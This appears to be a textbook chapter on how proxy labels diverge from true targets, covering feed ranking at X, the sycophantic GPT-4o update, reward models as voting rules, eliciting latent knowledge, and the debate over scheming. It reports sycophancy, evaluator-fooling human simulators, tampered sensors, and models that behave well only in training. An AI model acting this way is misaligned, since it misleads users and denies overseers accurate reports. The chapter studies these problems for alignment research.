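Social media companies want to keep people entertained so that they see more ads. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general to determine which post to show to which user at a given moment. Companies therefore record clicks, likes and replies, and train models to predict them. In April 2023, Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post.

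A ranking system then combines the predictions into one score, using weights that its designers must also choose. At X, a predicted reply has counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a like ranks above a post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply (0.27 against 0.20). Even if the predictions are exactly right, whether this is the right order depends on whether replying to a post means that the user wanted to see it.

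Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by asking users. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The second set controls for people's choices about whom to follow. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

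The 2023 preprint of the study by Milli and colleagues gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations (SD). Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological set. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 SD). Across all topics, its tweets showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) and made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD).

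Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline. The algorithm therefore did well on a behavioural measure, even though it chose political tweets that users said they didn't want.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by the answers to the survey question and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same, and fell only when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. So what people say they want is also a proxy if the aim is a healthier public debate. Economists often trust it less than behaviour, because people may give the answer they think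 the researcher wants.

The study shows that the two measures differ, but not which is closer to what is good for users. It also covered only one moment in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The engagement algorithm had already selected half of the tweets available for re-ranking, so a platform that could choose from every post might get different results.

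In a later field study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using a different measure. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify those values in posts. Users' own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

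Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with theirs. An algorithm that weights replies heavily would then show Democrats more such posts. The evidence on replies is thin, because they made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement. If that share holds for the 961 events the researchers could match to values, only about 65 were replies. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the explanation causally.

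### User feedback in the training of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

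OpenAI trained this update with reinforcement learning, so it is not strictly a case of ERM going wrong. After an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI scored the model's responses with several reward signals, including a newly added one that used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give to ChatGPT's answers. Users have not yet rated a response that the model has just written, so a signal of this kind has to estimate how they would react. Developers usually build one by supervised learning on past ratings, though OpenAI's accounts do not describe how this one worked. With that method, a thumbs-up is the label, and it stands in for whether the answer was good for the person who asked.

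According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, although neither signal has changed.

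The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, more cautious account, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, including some to the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data, may each have contributed. OpenAI published no comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings signal, and going back to the old model reversed every change at once. The episode shows that the finished model was sycophantic, but we have only the company's judgement of how much user ratings contributed.

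Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials measure things like thumbs-up ratings and which of two answers people prefer, so they were likely to share any bias in the new training signal. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the numbers looked good. Its published guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

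A Society of Actuaries review similarly judged the accuracy of ten widely used health care risk algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted costs. The resulting scores could not show whether cost was the right label.

### How common the gap is

Case studies can prove that the label differs from the target in systems that affect many people. With enough access, they can also identify the cause, as changing the label did in the health-care case. They cannot show what share of deployed systems have this problem, because researchers pick cases where they suspect a problem or happen to have data, and companies tend to explain failures that the public has already noticed.

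The health-care case supports the broadest conclusion of the three. The manufacturer found the same pattern in national data, and according to the actuaries' review, predicting costs was normal across the industry. It is reasonable to expect similar disparities wherever a system uses cost as a label for need and some groups get less care than others with the same illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues also list likely examples outside health care, such as police data that record more crime where officers look harder for it, but they did not measure them.

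Estimating how common the gap is would require a representative sample of deployed systems and, for each one, a separate measure of the quantity of interest. That measure is often missing, since designers tend to use a proxy when nobody has recorded the quantity they want to predict. The hospital was unusual in having blood test results for the same patients whose costs the system predicted.

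## Arguments about human judgement as the label

Nobody can write down in advance what makes every possible chatbot answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore use human judgements to train language models, as OpenAI did when it added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o. Even when labelling is careful, annotators disagree with each other, and sometimes they are all wrong.

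### Reward models

A reward model is a predictor r that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score. To train one, developers show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response they prefer. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one, the loss for that comparison is

ln(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

This is the logistic loss from the discussion of surrogate losses, applied to the difference between two scores. Picking the r with the smallest average loss over the recorded comparisons is ERM. It is also maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

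1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

When two responses' scores differ by 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one is 73%. When they differ by 3, it is 95%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses with high scores, usually with a KL term that keeps it close to the original model.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all annotators share one underlying set of scores. If 40% of them disagree with the majority, it treats their choices as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when people's preferences actually differ, fitting one score per response combines them, much as an election does.

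### What the scores mean when annotators disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and annotators compare every pair equally often. The table shows the percentage of annotators who prefer each row's response to each column's. The last column gives the scores that minimise the loss if the model can give each response any score. Only differences between scores matter, so C's is set to zero.

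| Response | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other responses, but B gets the highest score. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which happens when the average win rate the model predicts for each response equals its actual one. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so a response with a higher actual average win rate must have a higher score. The fitted model implies that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B, because three scores cannot reproduce all the percentages in the table.

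Voting theorists call ranking by average win rate the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models follow this rule whenever the model's input omits something that affects the annotators' choices, such as who they are. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of this, in which three of five people like blue best but red wins.

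B may well be the better choice. Every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. The Borda count tends to favour such compromises, and critics say it favours bland answers. But a developer who chose the logistic loss because it is easy to minimise has also chosen the Borda count, probably without considering other voting rules.

The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. If annotators compare only A and B, A wins. If the developer adds C, which they all rank below B, B wins. C could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours. Its guarantee requires annotators to be almost evenly split between nearly identical responses, so it would not help much with a paraphrase that everyone can see is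 worse.

Small changes in labelling can also change the voting rule. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. This ranks the options by how many majority contests each one wins, which puts A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that training also respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

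Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely report the ranking A, C, B, the average win rates become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so A, the majority's favourite, wins.

### Strength of preference

Comparisons do not record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives advice on college applications, mostly to students from high-income families. These students would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the reward model learns to give such information a low score, however much it would help the poorer students.

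Suppose 20% of the students each gain 10 units of benefit from the information and the other 80% each lose 1 unit. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including the information is better. If that 20% gained only 1 unit each, the average would be −0.6 and leaving it out would be better. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. They also show that the problem disappears under some conditions, such as when the differences between annotators are random noise with the same bell-shaped distribution for every response.

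In one public dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the more harmless one. A reward model trained on all the comparisons has no information about which criterion each annotator used. Researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often the model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. This happened in 52.4% of cases after training on the helpfulness comparisons, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% after training on both.

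They then trained a model that returns a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of that distribution. The distribution tends to be wide where the labels conflict, so this ranking penalises contested responses. The harmful answer now ranked first 13.4% of the time. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of comparison. Penalising contested responses makes sense when the conflict is about harm, but in the grant example it could suppress the information that poorer students need.

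### Restricted reward models and other voting rules

The Borda result assumes that the model can give every response its own score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes scores from features, and this can override even unanimous preferences. For example, suppose a model's score is a constant times the length of the response. If all annotators prefer a ten-line response to a one-line or two-line response, but prefer the one-line response to the two-line response, the constant that minimises the loss is positive. The model then ranks the two-line response above the one-line response, contrary to every annotator's preference.

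The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, but linear reward models cannot implement it, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Halpern and colleagues present a theorem from that work showing that linear models can violate unanimity under a wide range of losses, including hinge loss, so switching to another standard loss does not solve the problem.

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a way of answering, possibly random, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative. In the example, the result is A. When majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it chooses randomly among the three responses. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use only such comparisons, it has essentially the best worst-case guarantee for average benefit when annotators are highly consistent.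 It is still a voting rule, but a developer who adopts it chooses that rule deliberately.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

No voting rule helps when all the annotators lack the same information. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, sets out this problem. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a sequence of actions, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people.

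Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. To predict the footage correctly, the model may need to represent the tampering internally, even though nobody could see it on screen. ARC asks how to train a system to report such information. One natural approach is to train a second predictor, called a reporter, on cases labelled by people. The reporter takes the first model's internal activations and a question, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, and returns an answer.

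ARC considers two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reports what the model's activations represent about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Wherever people are right, the two give the same answers and so have the same loss.

Suppose tampering fooled the people who labelled 10 of 1,000 cases. The direct translator gives answers that differ from those 10 labels, so its empirical risk under zero-one loss is 1%. The human simulator's is zero, so ERM selects it. As with medical costs used as a label for medical need, more data of the same kind would not help.

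Removing all the evaluator's mistakes from the training labels would let an honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator score equally well in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves both parts of this argument for a formal model of agents. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may return either an honest agent or a simulator.

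Real training methods favour some models over others that fit the data equally well, as the experiments on architecture and optimisers showed, so they could favour the direct translator. ARC worries that they may favour the human simulator instead. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the AI and the human as each having a network of causes and effects. The direct translator has to map one network's hidden causes onto the other's, and they may have little in common. The human simulator only has to translate the observations, and then makes the inferences a person would make.

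### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC held a contest for solutions. It wanted methods that work in the worst case, so it rejected any proposal for which it could describe a plausible situation where training would still produce a bad reporter.

One group of proposals used the fact that a human simulator contains a model of human judgement. Access to its workings should make it easier to predict what people will say, so training could penalise reporters whose workings help with that prediction. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a simulator whose workings are scrambled. It gives the same answers, but unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so it could escape the penalty. If simulating a person is much simpler than direct translation, even the scrambled simulator may be simpler than direct translation, and a preference for simplicity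 would not exclude it.

Another approach uses the fact that a human simulator needs only the footage to produce its answers. Training could reward reporters whose answers also vary with parts of the model's activations that do not affect the footage. But a human simulator can meet this requirement by randomising some of its behaviour, for instance by letting an irrelevant activation change an occasional answer. Its answers then depend on more than the footage but are no more accurate about the diamond.

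Better evaluators would reduce the number of mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes varying the evaluator's strength during training, telling the model which standard applies, and asking it at deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This gives the model evidence about how judgements improve with better oversight, but it does not determine how the model extrapolates beyond the levels used in training. If training uses five levels of oversight, the data fit both a model that answers truthfully when asked for a sixth and one that repeats its level-five answer.

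These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Experiments are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A linear predictor trained on the models' activations usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. But the researchers had built in the errors themselves and could check every answer, which nobody can do in the difficult cases.

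As of mid-2026 the problem remains open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not solve it, and leaves out part of the difficulty by assuming that the developers and the agent share the same set of variables. Its impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on an agent's behaviour, so methods that examine a network's internal workings might still succeed.

### The training objective and the acquired goal

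A system can also produce the right answers in training because it is pursuing some other goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The base optimiser is the learning algorithm, which searches for weights that give a low loss. The resulting network is a mesa-optimiser if it itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on some internal objective.

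Every trained system is optimised for something, but it need not be an optimiser itself. A search for short routes may produce a table of memorised routes, but looking up a route in that table involves no search. A program that compares routes on request does search, and it might minimise travel time even if its designers wanted it to minimise distance. If both criteria pick the same routes in training, the loss is the same. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making a system's internal objective match the intended one.

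An internal objective may still be a poor guide to what a system does. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope describe a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. More search would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but they see no reason to expect it to find a plan for blackmailing the hospital's administrators. Their example shows that a system can contain an objective without pursuing it competently in the wider world, though it does not rule out systems that do.

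### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training largely as part of a plan to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human-level, has coherent goals, understands its own situation and was trained with roughly the methods of the time.

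The counting argument for expecting schemers compares how many goals would produce good performance with and without scheming. A model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well now would help it achieve that goal later. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers with high reward, so other things being equal, training should find a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

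Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly all the remaining problems, yet the network did well on new ones. They conclude that it is a mistake to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

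In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger and others replied that one should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It predicts scheming only if schemers have more settings than honest models, and nobody has measured whether they do. A schemer's goal could be very simple, which would increase the number of settings. But a schemer also has to track both the truth and the impression it wants to give, which might reduce that number.

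### Counting needs a measure

The fire alarms show how much the method of counting matters. Each alarm sounds when a × heat + b × smoke exceeds a cutoff c. We draw a and b uniformly between −1 and 1, draw c uniformly from a range around zero, and keep only the draws that fit the training data. The table gives the percentage of the remaining draws that produce each alarm.

| Range of c | AND | Copies heat | Copies smoke | OR |
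|---|---|---|---|---|
| −½ to ½ | 2.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 37.8 |
| −1 to 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| −2 to 2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Four functions fit the data in every row, but the probability of AND varies by a factor of nine. A measure (a rule that assigns a probability to each set of possibilities) could give any one of the four 99%. So we can't infer anything about which function training will return from the number that fit the data. A post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is ⅓, ½ or ¼, depending on how one draws the chord.

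One reader replied that almost any reasonable measure would still give friendly goals a tiny share. The table offers some support for this kind of reply, since a homeowner who wants OR is more likely than not to get something else in every row. But the rows all come from one family of measures, and training can follow a very different one, as when doubling the smoke reading made gradient descent choose the smoke sensor. The post's author answers with an analogy from biology. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might well produce one without legs, but evolution favoured legs. (The next section covers an argument that relies on the opposite claim, that dangerous predictors are rare.)

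Belrose and Pope's reply therefore succeeds against the strict counting argument, but the success of deep learning only weakly supports their own figure of 0.1%. Researchers can see that training seldom produces a network that has merely memorised its training data, because such a network fails on held-out examples. A capable schemer, however, would pass the same tests as an honest model. Estimating how often training would produce schemers requires knowing which internal mechanisms it tends to produce among those that behave alike when tested. Belrose and Pope briefly present some evidence of this kind, but it does not yield a numerical estimate. They cite, for example, a tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

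The agent that ignored the coin in the video game is a more hopeful case. One participant in the discussion pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent pursue it. A vast number of strange rules also fitted those episodes, but training found the intended one. This worked because an agent that ran to the old location lost reward whenever the coin was somewhere else. A schemer would behave well in any episode it recognised as training, so developers could not expose it this way unless it mistook a test for real use.

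## Taking the target from a probability model

When tampered footage fools an annotator, ERM treats the resulting label as the right answer. A statistician might instead treat the label as evidence about the diamond and allow for how often footage fools people. This requires a probability model of how the data came about. Such a model can also supply a loss, and some researchers want to use the model to define the target itself.

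### Losses from noise models

Suppose each label is g(x) plus random noise, where g is an unknown function in the model class. If the noise has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ², the log loss of a label y is

−ln p(y | x) = (y − g(x))² / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

Maximum likelihood picks the g with the smallest total log loss. The factor 1/2σ² and the last term are the same for every g, so this is also the g with the smallest total squared error. Laplace noise has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise and produces very large deviations more often. Its density is (1/2b) exp(−|y − g(x)|/b), where b measures the spread, so its log loss is

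−ln p(y | x) = |y − g(x)| / b + ln(2b)

and maximum likelihood minimises absolute loss.

For the five patients who stayed 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 days, the Gaussian model gives an estimate of 4 days and the Laplace model gives 2. The data can help us choose between the two models. When σ and b are set to their best values, the Laplace model gives these stays 2.9 times the probability density that the Gaussian does, because its sharp peak fits the four short stays better.

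With enough data, squared loss finds the mean whatever the noise distribution, as an earlier section showed, so using it does not require assuming Gaussian noise. The noise model matters more when data are limited. If the noise is Laplace, the mean and median of the labels coincide, but the average of a large sample has about twice the variance of its median. Estimating the centre with squared loss therefore takes about twice as many examples as with absolute loss. If the noise is Gaussian, absolute loss needs about 57% more examples than squared loss.

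### The likelihood and the task loss

Squared error can express how improbable a large deviation is, when used in a likelihood, or how bad a mistake is, when used as a task loss. A hospital's data may have Gaussian noise even if the hospital considers a missing bed nine times as bad as an empty one.

Bayesian decision theory keeps the two apart. It combines a prior with the likelihood to get a posterior, averages the hypotheses' forecasts using the posterior as weights, and then picks the prediction z with the smallest expected task loss:

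Σ loss(z, y) p(y | x, data)

where the sum runs over the possible labels y.

In the fire alarm example, this procedure can give different users different functions from the same data. If one of the four functions describes real fires and each has a prior probability of ¼, the posterior probabilities are also ¼, because all four fit the recorded labels perfectly. Two of the four return 1 for smoke without heat, and two return 1 for heat without smoke, so the probability of a fire is ½ in either case. A homeowner for whom a missed fire is nine times as bad as a false alarm should want the alarm to sound whenever the probability of a fire exceeds 10%, which gives OR. An archive keeper for whom a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed fire should want it to sound only above 90%, which gives AND.

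Each user now has a reason for their function. But the ½ came entirely from the prior. If the prior had put 97% on AND and 1% on each of the others, the homeowner would get AND too.

Lemm (2001), in *Empirical risk minimization*, describes ERM and the Bayesian approach as two ways to seek a small expected risk. The Bayesian models the unknown P, while ERM replaces it with the observed frequencies. Lemm notes that the examples alone often do not determine a solution, so users of ERM add regularisation terms. These correspond to the Bayesian's prior, but in ERM they are a technical device. Users of ERM typically choose the strength of these terms by trying several values on held-out data, while a strict Bayesian puts a prior on the strength and averages over it.

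### ERM as a belief about the data

In *Empirical Risk Minimization is an incomplete inductive principle*, Minka (2000) objected that ERM uses the task loss but is agnostic about how the data arise, so it covers only "half of the story". Minka claimed that ERM is equivalent to Bayesian decision theory with a particular prior. One can reconstruct this equivalence with the Dirichlet process, which is a prior over whole distributions. Minka also connects this process with frequentist methods.

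A Dirichlet process has a base distribution G, which is a first guess at P, and a weight α, which measures how many examples that guess is worth. McGill University's *The Dirichlet Process and the Bayesian Bootstrap* gives the formula for updating it. After n examples, the next pair (x, y) is a fresh draw from G with probability α/(α + n), and otherwise a copy of one of the examples, each equally likely. The expected loss of a predictor f on the next case is therefore

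α/(α + n) × (expected loss of f under G) + n/(α + n) × R_n(f)

As α shrinks to zero, only the empirical risk R_n(f) remains. A Bayesian with this prior who has to pick a predictor from the class F would minimise R_n, as ERM does.

In this limit, the Bayesian is certain that every future case will be an exact copy of a past one. Nobody believes this about photographs or blood-pressure readings. If it were true, the memoriser from the first section would predict perfectly. The belief also gives no reason to restrict the model class, because someone who trusts their probabilities cannot expect to do worse with more options. People who use ERM do restrict the class, so they must be relying on other beliefs about the data.

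ERM can be justified without this prior, because the bounds on its estimation error hold for every P. The equivalence therefore does not refute ERM, but it does count against the idea that ERM is neutral because it has no explicit prior.

If α is positive, G can break ties. Suppose G makes all four sensor readings equally likely, with a 90% chance of fire if either sensor reads 1 and a 10% chance otherwise. Under G, OR is wrong 10% of the time, each copying alarm 30% and AND 50%. With α = 1 and 1,000 examples, G has a weight of about a thousandth, which is enough to select OR because the examples do not distinguish the four alarms.

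A positive α can also produce a familiar form of regularisation. In linear regression, let G make the features uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and make the label independent of them. The expected squared error of weights w under G is then |w|² plus a constant, so the Bayesian minimises

Σ (y_i − w·x_i)² + α|w|²

This method is called ridge regression. With the single training example used earlier, x = (1,1) and y = 1, setting α = 0.1 gives two weights of about 0.476, close to the 0.5 that gradient descent reached from zero. The penalty has the same effect as adding α imaginary examples in which the features are useless for predicting the label, and a designer can ask whether that is a sensible assumption. *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Bariletto and Ho, 2024) combines the Dirichlet process with an aversion to uncertainty about P,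 and connects the result to ridge regression and to LASSO, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares.

### A dispute over hidden probabilities

Similar complaints came up in an online exchange between an advocate of singular learning theory and a researcher who had written papers on ERM. The critic described ERM as a corrupted form of maximum likelihood. Statisticians used to start from a model of the data and derive the loss from it, whereas ERM starts from the loss and leaves the model implicit. The critic admitted that this had done little practical harm, since trying out losses freely had produced better learning systems than worrying about how to justify them. But starting from the loss makes it harder to think clearly about systems that output probabilities, such as language models, or about data that are not independent.

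The critic also objected that risk discards information. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and two classifiers each give random-looking answers that are right half the time. They have equal risk, yet one may return 1 exactly where the other returns 0. Low error rates limit such disagreement, as they do with predictive multiplicity, but only on cases drawn from P.

To compare two functions directly, one has to choose a measure of distance between them, often defined by a norm. Suppose two probability predictors agree except on one case in a million, where one returns 0 and the other 1. Their largest difference is 1, the greatest possible, but their average difference is 0.000001. The critic argued that learning theorists use the largest difference by default, through uniform convergence, without asking whether it is the right choice.

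This misdescribes uniform convergence, which takes a maximum over the predictors in a class, not over inputs, and never compares two predictors input by input. The broader point still holds, because a designer who fears rare disasters needs to know the largest difference between two predictors on any input, and equal risks give no information about it.

The defender replied that ERM solves a well-defined problem, which is to find, with high probability and for any distribution P, a predictor almost as good as the best in the class. It is debatable whether this problem captures real learning. The defender agreed that requiring the guarantee to hold for the worst possible P is a weakness, and that neural networks work even where the theory offers no guarantee. But someone who only wants good predictions need not model the whole distribution first, and Vapnik had advised against solving a more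 general problem as an intermediate step.

The hospital example supports this advice. Suppose again that a missing bed costs nine times as much as an empty one, and that the five stays are in their true proportions. One can either fit a noise model and use its 90th percentile for length of stay, or minimise the quantile loss directly.

| Method | Prediction (days) | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
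| Gaussian model | 9.8 | 1.22 |
| Laplace model | 6.5 | 1.55 |
| Quantile loss directly | 13 | 0.90 |

Both noise models are wrong about long stays, and the one with the higher likelihood leads to the worse decision. A correct model would have given the right answer for any loss, usually from fewer examples. The critic later agreed with the defence and called the original attack outdated and a little too eager to provoke.

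### When the truth lies outside the model

A probability model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution. Vituri and Feder (2026) study this case under log loss in *Misspecified Universal Learning*. The best member of a class of models is then the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. A learner's regret is the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds that member's.

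Suppose the class for the five patients is the Poisson distributions. The closest one has a mean of 4 and gives a stay of 13 days or more a probability of about 0.03%, while the true figure is 20%. As records accumulate, a Bayesian who considers only Poisson distributions becomes increasingly certain of the one with mean 4.

Vituri and Feder prove a formula for the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee. It is the largest value, over all priors on the possible truths, of

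(information about the truth in the next outcome, given past outcomes) − (average KL divergence from the truth to the class)

Truths far from the class add little to the worst-case regret, because even the best member of the class does badly on them and its loss is subtracted. Under certain conditions, the worst-case regret is therefore about the same as if the truth were in the class.

A learner can have low regret and still make terrible predictions, because regret measures its loss only relative to the best member of the class. In one of their examples, the class allows only some of the outcomes that can occur. With three allowed outcomes, the worst-case regret is about 1/n, or 0.001 after 1,000 observations, however many other outcomes are possible. But every member of the class gives a fourth outcome probability zero, so if that outcome can occur, even the best member has an infinite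 expected log loss.

The general pattern also has exceptions. Vituri and Feder repeat an example of a class with infinitely many parameters that is easy to learn, although the distributions very close to it are far more varied. A measure of the difficulty of learning grows like log n for the class and like (log n)² for those nearby distributions.

When the model is misspecified, a posterior can also concentrate on a bad classifier. In the earlier example with scores of the form wx, minimising logistic loss gave a negative w, although any positive w would have made far fewer errors. If a Bayesian puts a prior on w and uses the corresponding probability model, the posterior concentrates more and more tightly on that same negative value as data accumulate.

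Bayes estimates can fail to converge on the truth even when the prior is broad enough to cover every distribution. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives fairly natural examples of estimating a location in which this happens because the Dirichlet prior is used too aggressively.

The situation is better if the prior covers a countable list of models and gives the true one a positive probability w. The Bayesian's forecasts are a weighted average of the models' forecasts, so they give any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true model gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the Bayesian's total log loss never exceeds the true model's by more than ln(1/w). If a model that takes L bits to describe has weight 2^(−L) and the true model takes a million bits, the extra log loss is at most about 693,000, or less than a millionth per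 observation over a trillion observations.

### Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to use a posterior of this kind as the training target for a powerful AI system. They worry that systems trained to imitate people, or to win their approval, may pick up goals that nobody specified. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would predict what agents do and what actions cause without having goals of its own.

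Its predictor gives probabilities to statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". It can't give a probability to "Hello!", but it can give one to the statement that a particular person said "Hello!". Before training, a process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation sorts all the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements become facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. When the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the predictor learns that the society made the claim. The claim itself is a separate statement whose truth is unobserved, so it needs its own probability.

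The probability that a claim is true can differ from the probability that a source will assert it. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of ½, and independent sources assert it 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Each assertion doubles the odds, so after three assertions the odds are 8 to 1 and the claim is 89% likely to be true. The probability that a fourth source will assert it is 76%. A model trained to imitate text would learn to estimate the second kind of probability, while Scientist AI is supposed to give either, depending on the query. If the sources were just as likely to assert the claim when it was false, their assertions would leave its probability at ½.

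Most records will be communication acts, so the predictor might never learn to handle plain questions of fact. To prevent this, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for each record. If someone asserted x, one of the proposed statements must be "x is true". Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will dominate the posterior, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many settings. They think this assumption should be tested in any actual system.

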